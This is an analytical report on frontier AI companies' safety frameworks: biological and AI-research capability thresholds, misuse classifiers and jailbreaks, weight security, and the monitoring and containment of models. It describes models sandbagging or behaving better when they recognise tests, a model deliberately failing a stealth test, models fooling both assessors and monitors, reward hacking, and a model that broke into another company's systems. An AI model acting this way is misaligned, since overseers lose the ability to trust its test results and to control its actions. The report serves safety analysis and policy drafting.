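Finally, the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic considers both the version it intends to release and the trend across earlier versions from the same training run. It does not commit in advance to a score that would decide the question, and its Responsible Scaling Policy says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", though he adds that this usually produces good decisions.

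### Showing an ability and failing to rule it out

Testers who want to show that a model has a dangerous capability need a demonstration so close to the real task that nobody could reasonably doubt the model could do the rest. Ruling the capability out requires the model to fail, despite the testers' best efforts to help it succeed, at a task that any model with the capability could do. Many results neither prove the capability nor rule it out. For example, planning a route to a pathogen well is necessary for the harm, but it doesn't prove the danger if nobody has carried out the plan.

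As models improve, they pass more of these necessary tests, until a company has none left that could show a model is below the threshold. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to the model's *System card*, the company could not rule out that it gave the kind of help that called for the third AI Safety Level, and released it with that level's safeguards. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

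Developers have good reason to act when they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, if a false alarm would do much less harm than a missed crossing. Unnecessary filters annoy some biologists and cost money, but failing to add filters that are needed could contribute to a catastrophe. The same reasoning explains why Anthropic "conservatively" treats its newest models as having crossed the lower threshold, although it finds it hard to say with full confidence that they have.

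The practice has also spread to the higher threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It then restricted access to a wider range of biological research abilities, which is most of what its policy requires once a model crosses the threshold. It kept the same restrictions for Mythos 5.1.

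This is prudent, but it can leave outsiders with less information. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards are already in place. If the company later wants to relax a safeguard, or someone finds a way around it, the public record will contain less about how dangerous the model is without that safeguard. A drafter could require the company to publish its best estimate of the capability even when the estimate wouldn't change the safeguards.

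### The higher biological threshold in autumn 2026

Anthropic's case that its models remain below the higher threshold depends heavily on people's judgments of the models' work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, overconfidence and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert rated the model as equal to a world-leading expert, but the panel was small and its members disagreed. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. The highest ratings matter more than the median when ruling out a capability, because an attacker needs only one person who can get good work out of the model.

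One exercise produced contrary evidence. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That is close to what the higher threshold describes, though a plant pathologist with a doctorate is much easier to recruit than one of the world's leading weapons specialists. No team worked without the model, so the model's contribution is also uncertain.

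Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, reaches the same conclusions, treating the model as past the lower threshold and below the higher one. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the higher threshold.

In November, Anthropic reached the same decision about Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. The results Mowshowitz quotes look less like a continuation of earlier ones. Graders estimated that without Mythos 5.2, people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what the teams submitted, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the exercises were comparable, the estimate nearly doubled in seven weeks. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours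 without the model. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic could answer by publishing a provisional feasibility score at which it would presume a model had crossed the threshold, while keeping the right to explain why a particular result was misleading.

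### Test scores and real help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) examined whether high scores on biology tests mean that a model helps novices in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted five laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus from genetic material, and the main measure was how many of them completed the core set.

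In the AI group, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

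The trial is good evidence that test scores exaggerate what novices can do with a model. Knowing the right answer is only part of laboratory work, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that a step has gone wrong. But the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and didn't test the expert teams in Anthropic's higher threshold. A company therefore can't use the result to clear a model released in late 2026. The design is still usable, and although it is slow and expensive, it directly measures how much a model helps people.

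### Measuring automated AI research

The companies can observe AI research directly because it happens in-house. Anthropic has used evidence from tasks, staff surveys and the measured pace of progress.

Automated research tasks were the first tests to stop being informative. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every such task in the company's set, so the set could no longer show whether one strong model was better than another. Another test measures how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 is a reason not to read much into differences of a few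 percentage points.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used tasks in their 2025 assessments. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 included 20 problems from its own research and engineering, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems built by METR. Neither company found that its model had reached the company's threshold for AI research. Real bottlenecks are good tasks because the company already knows they held people up, but success on them would not show how much the model speeds up the whole company.

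Staff surveys have different weaknesses. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automated it.

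Even an accurate survey would measure productivity, which has to rise much more than twofold before progress doubles. Cotra estimates how much researchers' labor would have to speed up for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast as usual. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labor, so labor would have to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). She arrives at about 10 because new ideas also get harder to find as research advances. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, but both figures are too rough for their agreement to prove much.

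Anthropic also measures the pace of progress by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single index and looking at how steeply it rises. According to Mowshowitz, the estimated acceleration was at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card, about 1.7 in a later one, and about 1.9 when METR could include recent internal models. Someone with access only to the public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

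*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve fastest.

Anthropic nevertheless decided in September that Opus 5.5 had not crossed the threshold. It said that the model was far from substituting for its researchers and that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The second reason sets a stricter test than the policy, which also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects and that AI only plausibly explains. The system card's wording may be shorthand, but a model could meet the policy's threshold without Anthropic observing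 a sustained, attributable doubling. Anthropic gave the same answer for Mythos 5.2 a day before it declared the threshold met, and Mowshowitz objected to that answer.

Anthropic had earlier promised that, from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, it would report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable frontier model, whether or not the model had crossed the research threshold. This is the same precaution as in biology, except that it requires analysis instead of filters.

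### Testing what a model tends to do

One convincing success is informative in a capability evaluation, but an alignment evaluation has to establish how often a model behaves undesirably across the situations it will meet. Even a rare failure may be the one that matters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's main alignment test, an automated audit that runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Statistically, if a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in a thousand, or up to about a thousand failures over a million tasks.

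Even this calculation is valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual or deliberately perform worse (sandbag). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its case on misalignment that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. METR had raised a similar concern about Claude Opus 4.6.

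Developers can make tests more realistic, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5 by adding longer tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. They can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though a model may suspect one without writing it down. A third method is to suppress internal patterns associated with recognizing a test. When Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. Such experiments give a rough idea of how much a model's good behavior depends on recognizing a test, if the researchers have found the right patterns.

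Realism also creates a problem, because a model that has learned to expect simulations may treat a real system as one, as happened in several 2026 tests that reached real companies. No amount of realism removes the incentive to look good for an examiner. Alignment test results are therefore best treated as one part of the evidence and checked against records of how the model behaved in actual use.

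Anthropic accepts that its models have reached its misalignment threshold, and now uses the tests to estimate the remaining risk. For Mythos Preview, it put that risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", according to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations. By September the estimate was "low". Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat better than earlier models at acting covertly, but did not think this raised the risk above the level in the August assessment.

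### What outside testers can see

Outside testers can try methods the company has not thought of and say things the company would rather not say. How much weight their agreement deserves depends on what the company let them examine, and METR's access varied a great deal in its work with Anthropic in 2026.

Before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had API access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR wrote that its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic's system card describes the external findings as consistent with Anthropic's own determination. Both statements are accurate, but a hasty reader could mistake the short test for an audit.

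Reviews of documents examine the developer's argument more closely than the model itself. For a review published in March, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made minor edits in response to its comments but did not change their conclusions.

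METR's study of research acceleration was the most extensive. Over 11 weeks, Lorica reports, a small team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could again remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. That right is worth copying, because without it readers can't tell whether important evidence has been removed from a report.

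Brinsa reports that METR, after reading the private Risk Report, thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, Anthropic had written privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

Government institutes can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons, and they don't depend on the company for business. In September 2025, Anthropic described giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that they could test the safeguards as well as the model. The UK institute also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the institutes don't test every model for every danger, and nobody outside OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement.

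### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's biological tests would give advance notice of a sudden jump in ability. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time the company finds that the familiar weaknesses remain. He expects that at some point "someone will figure out a way to overcome the ways these models fail". He thinks Mythos 5.2 was probably not that point.

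The reasoning behind the higher threshold makes this worry serious. Anthropic's models already do much of the work well, and a few shared weaknesses, such as poor judgment about which ideas are new, keep them below the threshold. If one improvement in training fixed all those weaknesses, the models could cross it quickly. An existing model could also cross it months after the company finished testing, if users found a way to combine several copies that catch each other's errors.

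Anthropic has acknowledged in general terms that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. In 2024, it argued that its lack of a reliable safety margin posed little risk while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, and that it might later need quantitative predictions. Its August Risk Report lists sudden change with scale as a limitation of its argument about misalignment. Anthropic also tests several versions of a model during training, which could reveal a jump before release. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and OpenAI's forecasts serve a similar purpose, but an alert set slightly below a threshold is useful only if a model spends some time between the alert level and the threshold.

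Anthropic already takes a better approach in biology, where it applies most of the safeguards for the higher threshold before it believes a model has crossed that threshold. If a model's capabilities jump, the filters will already be in place, so the tests only need to be roughly right. The company can't protect itself as easily against a jump in a model's ability to automate research, because the most effective safeguard would be to use its own best model less.

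## Preventing misuse and theft of the model

When a company treats a model as past a misuse threshold, it has to keep a dangerous ability from a few people while keeping the model available to everyone else. According to a 2026 news report carried by the radio station WDBO, Anthropic found spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists misusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Others attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. Such people can try to get past the model's safeguards as customers, or they can steal a copy and run it without safeguards.

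### Between the request and the answer

The company first trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get around this with a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising a request so that the model answers anyway. Anthropic worries most about "universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. A jailbreak that works only once is of little use to someone building a weapon, who needs answers to many questions.

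The next safeguard is classifiers, separate models that screen the conversation. Anthropic uses classifiers that monitor what the user sends and what the model writes, and block "a narrow class of harmful information". Because these have to work while the user waits, Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers afterwards to find jailbreaks that the first ones missed.

An attacker usually has to try many times before a jailbreak works, and each failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice. Account controls make repeated attempts harder. OpenAI lists identity checks, rate limits, bans, and measures to stop banned users from returning under new names.

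Several imperfect layers can add up to a strong defense, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through all three, but if the same disguise works against every layer, one in ten still does. Testers therefore have to attack the whole system as well as each layer.

This is called red-teaming, and companies also pay outsiders to do it through bug bounties. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people who had attacked its biological weapons classifiers for bounties. Eight questions were each tested against three generations of classifiers, and the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic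 can now find weaknesses much sooner, but an attacker who built a similar system could too, so the speed of the company's repairs matters more.

### What the three companies promise

Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections consist of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard in the company's 2025 policy required it to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help, which allows for occasional successes. Anthropic also had to fix jailbreaks promptly, specify in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working, and extend the safeguards to copies of the model running on partners' systems.

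In version 3 of the policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" these protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained using written rules about permitted and forbidden content. For the higher biological and chemical threshold, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It expects to keep small groups from becoming significantly more dangerous, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. Anthropic also credits the ASL-3 standard with pushing it to develop more accurate safeguards.

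To show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, OpenAI has to establish at least one of the following for every plausible way a user could cause that harm:

- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous help out of the model.
- **Usage monitoring:** the company catches them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who have access won't use it for that harm.

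Each claim needs its own evidence. OpenAI suggests assessing robustness by measuring how much effort red-teamers need to succeed. It suggests assessing monitoring by measuring how many attacks the detectors catch, how quickly staff respond, and how many accounts testers can open without detection. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model, but now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses a tester's plain question would pass such a test even if a simple jailbreak would work.

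OpenAI also sets an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard. This makes "sufficiently" more definite inside the company, but the framework does not require OpenAI to publish the thresholds. A drafter who borrows the phrase should require publication, except for details that would help attackers.

Google DeepMind develops safeguards for the particular capability instead of following a fixed list, then tests them and estimates the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), the company adds a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for the intended use. It can deploy the model externally only after an internal review accepts the result.

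Google does not require these misuse safeguards for internal use. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against misuse by its own staff. Anthropic recommends that once a model can automate AI research, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This is much stricter than Google's approach, but Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations itself.

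### Reviewing accounts and trusting users

People can't read everything the classifiers flag. Suppose users send 100 million requests a day, and 100 of them are part of serious attempts to make a weapon. A classifier that catches 95 of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless requests would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, and only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. So automated systems have to sort the flags first, and people judge the cases that remain.

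OpenAI's examples of safeguards include automatic blocking where possible and human review otherwise. Investigators need records of past activity because a request may look harmless until someone reads it alongside others from the same account. Investigators can then ban the user or contact the police. OpenAI also requires staff to be on call around the clock for security incidents.

People also decide who may use a model with fewer restrictions. A vaccine researcher may need information that a classifier blocks. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed such access if other controls gave equivalent assurance, such as a combination of vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and a plan for incidents. Monitoring has to continue after approval, because a thief who takes over a trusted account also gets its exemptions.

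Exemptions can grow very large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors' conversations went without the bioweapon filters for eleven months, at about 400,000 a day. Contractors are easier to identify than the public, but that is far too many conversations for a small exception for trusted experts. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report, and its policy requires such reports to cover noteworthy departures from its safeguards. A framework should also require someone to check regularly that every safeguard is switched on for every group of users.

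These safeguards burden legitimate users in several ways. In the example above, 100,000 harmless requests trigger a filter every day. Biologists and security researchers would be affected more than most users because more of their questions resemble an attacker's. Applying for an exemption takes time and may be hardest for people without a well-known employer. Stored logs and human review also reduce privacy. Anthropic's original filters limited the burden by covering a narrow range of information, but its wider restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 affect much more ordinary research.

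### Protecting the weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without the company's classifiers or account checks, and can train away its refusals. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks levels of protection against theft by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| RAND level | Attacker | Use in the frameworks |
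|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Basis of Google's level 2+, for its weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs |
| SL3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Google's CCL for accelerated AI research |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | Google's CCL for automated AI research; Anthropic's industry recommendation for novel weapons and automated research |
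| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None, though Anthropic plans research into defenses against the best-resourced attackers |

Google's level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and a search for intruders already inside. When Google refers to a RAND level, it means the level's goals and not the specific measures RAND lists, so two companies at "SL3" may have quite different defenses.

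At SL3, Google may add controls that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone. SL4 may also require isolating the weights, securing data centers better, and reducing the number of ways attackers can get in. Developers can isolate weights by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them. If the weights take up two terabytes and only ten gigabytes can leave each day, copying them out takes 200 days, which gives security staff time to notice. But such limits slow researchers who need to move data, and Google warns that SL4 may have "substantial innovation costs".

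OpenAI requires a list of practices for High models and does not use RAND's scale. The practices include strictly limited access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and outside audits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no security standard for Critical models.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but not states that target the company specifically. Anthropic expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees in security and related work. In May 2025, the month it first applied the standard, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude all insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. It argued that a novice seeking a biological weapon was more likely to benefit from a universal jailbreak than from a theft, and that few employees were in a position to steal the model. The argument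 is plausible for novices, but the narrower standard omits some of the insiders whom SL3 should stop, and the timing makes the change look convenient.

The largest gap is at SL4. Anthropic's 2025 policy required, "at minimum", protection against theft by states for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3 instead recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", while Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research and extensive logging. Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November 2026, so its recommendation of SL4 now applies to its own situation, but it has not promised to reach that level. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that better security for the weights was one purpose of the delay.

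Google says that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". If several companies have equally capable models, a thief can choose the least protected one, so expensive security at one company achieves less. This argument is weaker for a company whose model is clearly ahead, because a thief can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. A framework could therefore make SL4 a firm requirement for any model substantially more capable than less protected ones.

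### When the company releases the weights

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download, study and adapt the model. This removes most misuse safeguards for the same reason that theft does. Anthropic's 2025 policy noted that its red-teaming standard might be "difficult or impossible" to meet for released weights, because users could probably remove the safeguards easily by fine-tuning the model. The developer also can't monitor use, ban anyone or fix copies already downloaded.

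Removing dangerous knowledge from the model or its training data, which OpenAI lists as a possible safeguard, is harder for a user to undo than training the model to refuse, because the user has to put the knowledge back. But the developer relies mainly on testing the model before release, and those tests have to cover what the model could do after others modify it.

OpenAI says testers should fine-tune a model if the company plans to release its weights, and it treats releasing an existing model's weights as a possible reason for a new assessment. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach its High capability threshold. Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, written when Meta was a leading publisher of open weights, set a simpler rule, under which Meta would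 keep a high-risk model inside the company until it had reduced the risk and would stop developing a critical-risk one.

Google gives itself more discretion. It may accept weaker security, even for a model that has reached a CCL, if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Open models have large benefits, especially for researchers who could not otherwise examine one. But Google gives no method for weighing these benefits against the risks, and it can't undo a release if it later finds that the decision was wrong. OpenAI's framework treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may achieve later. A developer of open-weight models therefore needs a wider safety margin than a company that can still change its filters.

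### The pause on new releases

A company that keeps its weights private can also delay a model's release until its misuse classifiers are ready. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve these classifiers. He wrote that they "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause, which is separate from the delay in pretraining, pushed back some launches. Amodei said it would end when the classifiers were better, not on a set date.

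*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim of the pause as making sure that safety measures keep up with the pace of development. Anthropic's written minimum would not ensure this by itself, because it compares new classifiers with the company's first ones, however much more capable the models have become. By pausing, Anthropic applied a stricter standard, at a cost to its own business. Others could more easily judge when the pause should end if the Responsible Scaling Policy specified how robust the classifiers must be for a more capable model.

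## Keeping models under human control in training and internal use

Developers have to limit what a model can access, monitor what it does and be able to stop it, because filters that block dangerous requests do little when a model does something its developer did not want without such a request. These controls have to start during training, since a model can affect real systems long before it has any customers. OpenAI has published a lot of detail about how it does this, most of it after one of its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

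### OpenAI's standard for a misaligned model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a misaligned model "circumventing human control and oversight and executing severe harms". OpenAI must identify every plausible known way this could happen and support at least one of five claims about each.

| Claim | What OpenAI has to show | Evidence it suggests |
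|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Value alignment | The model applies human values in new situations and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming (pursuing hidden aims) | Red-teamers' attempts to provoke harmful actions; the record of earlier models in use |
| Instruction alignment | The model understands and follows its instructions, and these rule out the paths to severe harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
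| System oversight | People and AI monitors detect and prevent harm or attempts to weaken safeguards | Red-teamers play or train a hostile agent, and the monitors catch a high share of what it does |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access and permissions it would need | Attacks on the real controls; tests of the model against simpler versions of them |

OpenAI offers this evidence as examples rather than a checklist, and says that many of the techniques need further research. The list is sensible but weaker than it looks, because a single claim is enough to meet the standard. Only the system oversight claim requires anyone to watch the model. OpenAI could therefore meet a standard about human oversight by arguing that the model has good values and needs little watching.

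The claims about values and instructions are also the hardest to establish, because they depend on how a model behaves in tests it may recognize as tests. A claim about oversight is easier to check, because red-teamers can replace the model with a deliberately hostile agent and count how often the monitors catch it. The result doesn't depend on the real model's intentions. A drafter who borrows this list should require the oversight claim and at least one other.

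Under system oversight, OpenAI also lists human approval of a model's actions, either by default or when a monitor raises a concern. Approving every action soon becomes impractical, since an agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour would need a decision every 1.8 seconds. If a monitor refers only 1% of them, the person gets one every three minutes, which is possible but tiring, and tired people tend to approve actions without checking them carefully. OpenAI sensibly suggests studying whether users with the right expertise understand the monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs.

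All of this applies to models at the High level. The framework has no equivalent standard yet for Critical models, so readers have to look at OpenAI's later posts to learn how it controls its most capable models.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's models have reached its misalignment threshold, so the company argues in its Risk Reports that they are unlikely to attempt serious sabotage and that restrictions and monitoring would limit what they could achieve. The reports' evidence about the models' tendencies comes from alignment assessments, mainly the automated audit described earlier.

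As with misuse filters, combining assessments with monitors adds the expected protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the assessments leave a 1% chance that a model would attempt serious sabotage in a given year, and the monitors would miss one attempt in ten. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected attempt is 0.1%. But a model that had learned to look good in an assessment might also look harmless to a monitor, and then the chance would be closer to 1%. A company that makes this argument should explain why its monitors would still work if its assessments were wrong.

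Anthropic plans to keep logs of its development work and have AI search them, a plan it calls "eyes on everything". The logs would cover people as well as models, which is wise because a malicious employee and a misaligned model may leave similar traces. A log can also reveal a pattern that no single alert would show, such as a series of small changes to training data over several weeks. But a log doesn't stop anything by itself, and its value depends on how soon it is searched and whether any person or model can alter it. The plan also means closely watching the company's own researchers, who may dislike it.

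Google DeepMind periodically assesses misalignment risk only after a model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. Flynn and colleagues announced in 2025 that Google would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities.

This spares Google a lot of unnecessary work on weaker models. But it makes oversight depend on a test of stealth, and a stealthy model might do badly on that test on purpose. A company that monitors every model above a general level of capability avoids this problem because it doesn't need to know whether a model is stealthy before it starts monitoring. A drafter who prefers Google's approach should at least replace "periodically" with a specific interval, or with an event such as giving the model access to a new system.

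### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

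The rule about failing is the more useful of these because it addresses an everyday form of misalignment, in which a model working on an ordinary task treats a restriction as just another obstacle. Training encourages this if it rewards only finished tasks. For the code to work, Microsoft would have to reward a model for stopping and reporting that it could not finish within the rules.

Microsoft could test this by giving a model tasks that are impossible without breaking a rule and counting how often it stops. It would also need tasks that are merely difficult, because a model that gave up at every error message would get a perfect score on the impossible ones.

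Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training at publication, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. For now, the code is evidence only of how Microsoft wants its models to behave. Even a model that followed the code perfectly would need monitoring, because its willingness to shut down is of little use if nobody notices when to shut it down.

### How OpenAI controls a model before release

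OpenAI described its current practice in posts on August 18, September 28 and November 18, 2026. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November post.

The procedure begins with documentation, which OpenAI wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those engineers already write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of those industries will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

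On the technical side, the September guidelines cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team must respond before senior leaders review the case. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan for pausing all affected runs.

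The dissent report is a good idea because the people who write a safety case for a training run usually want the run to go ahead. It will work only if the dissenter has enough time, can see the evidence and isn't penalized for making a persuasive case.

In reinforcement learning, a badly designed exercise can reward a model for a result it did not achieve. The model then learns to exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI therefore has people and software check the training data, and uses AI agents to find and repair faulty exercises. It also tracks whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and changes its behavior. In August, OpenAI added that it was applying its main alignment techniques to more stages of training and teaching models to be more honest about their actions and limitations.

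OpenAI doesn't yet trust this training to prevent harm, so during research it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers of containment. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI designed its network controls so that a single failure should not give a model unauthorized access. It also uses its strongest models to test the barriers continuously.

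Developers have good reasons to be strict at this stage, even though no customer can reach the model. A model in training hasn't finished its safety training or passed the reviews required for release. Researchers also use larger setups than the public does, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And models take vast numbers of actions during training that no person looks at individually.

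Monitoring has several stages because checking everything thoroughly would cost too much. Fast detectors first inspect the model's internal activity. Automated investigators then examine its actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI has expanded this system quickly. Previously, it concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run that involved tools. In August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model used tools, and of every use of Astra with tools. By November, it was monitoring all frontier-model inference (running a model to produce output) in research and internal deployment.

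The August post estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varied a lot between workloads. A company with enough hardware for 120 units of inference could therefore run 100 units of model and 20 of monitoring, while a competitor that did no monitoring could run 120 units of model. That is a reasonable amount of compute to use for knowing what the models are doing, but it is enough to tempt a team with a deadline to switch the monitors off for one experiment. Developers should specify in their frameworks who, if anyone, may switch them off.

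OpenAI aims to send the most serious alerts to its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes. The teams then have another 30 minutes to clear the alarm or pause the activity. They have to pause if they are unsure, which rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing.

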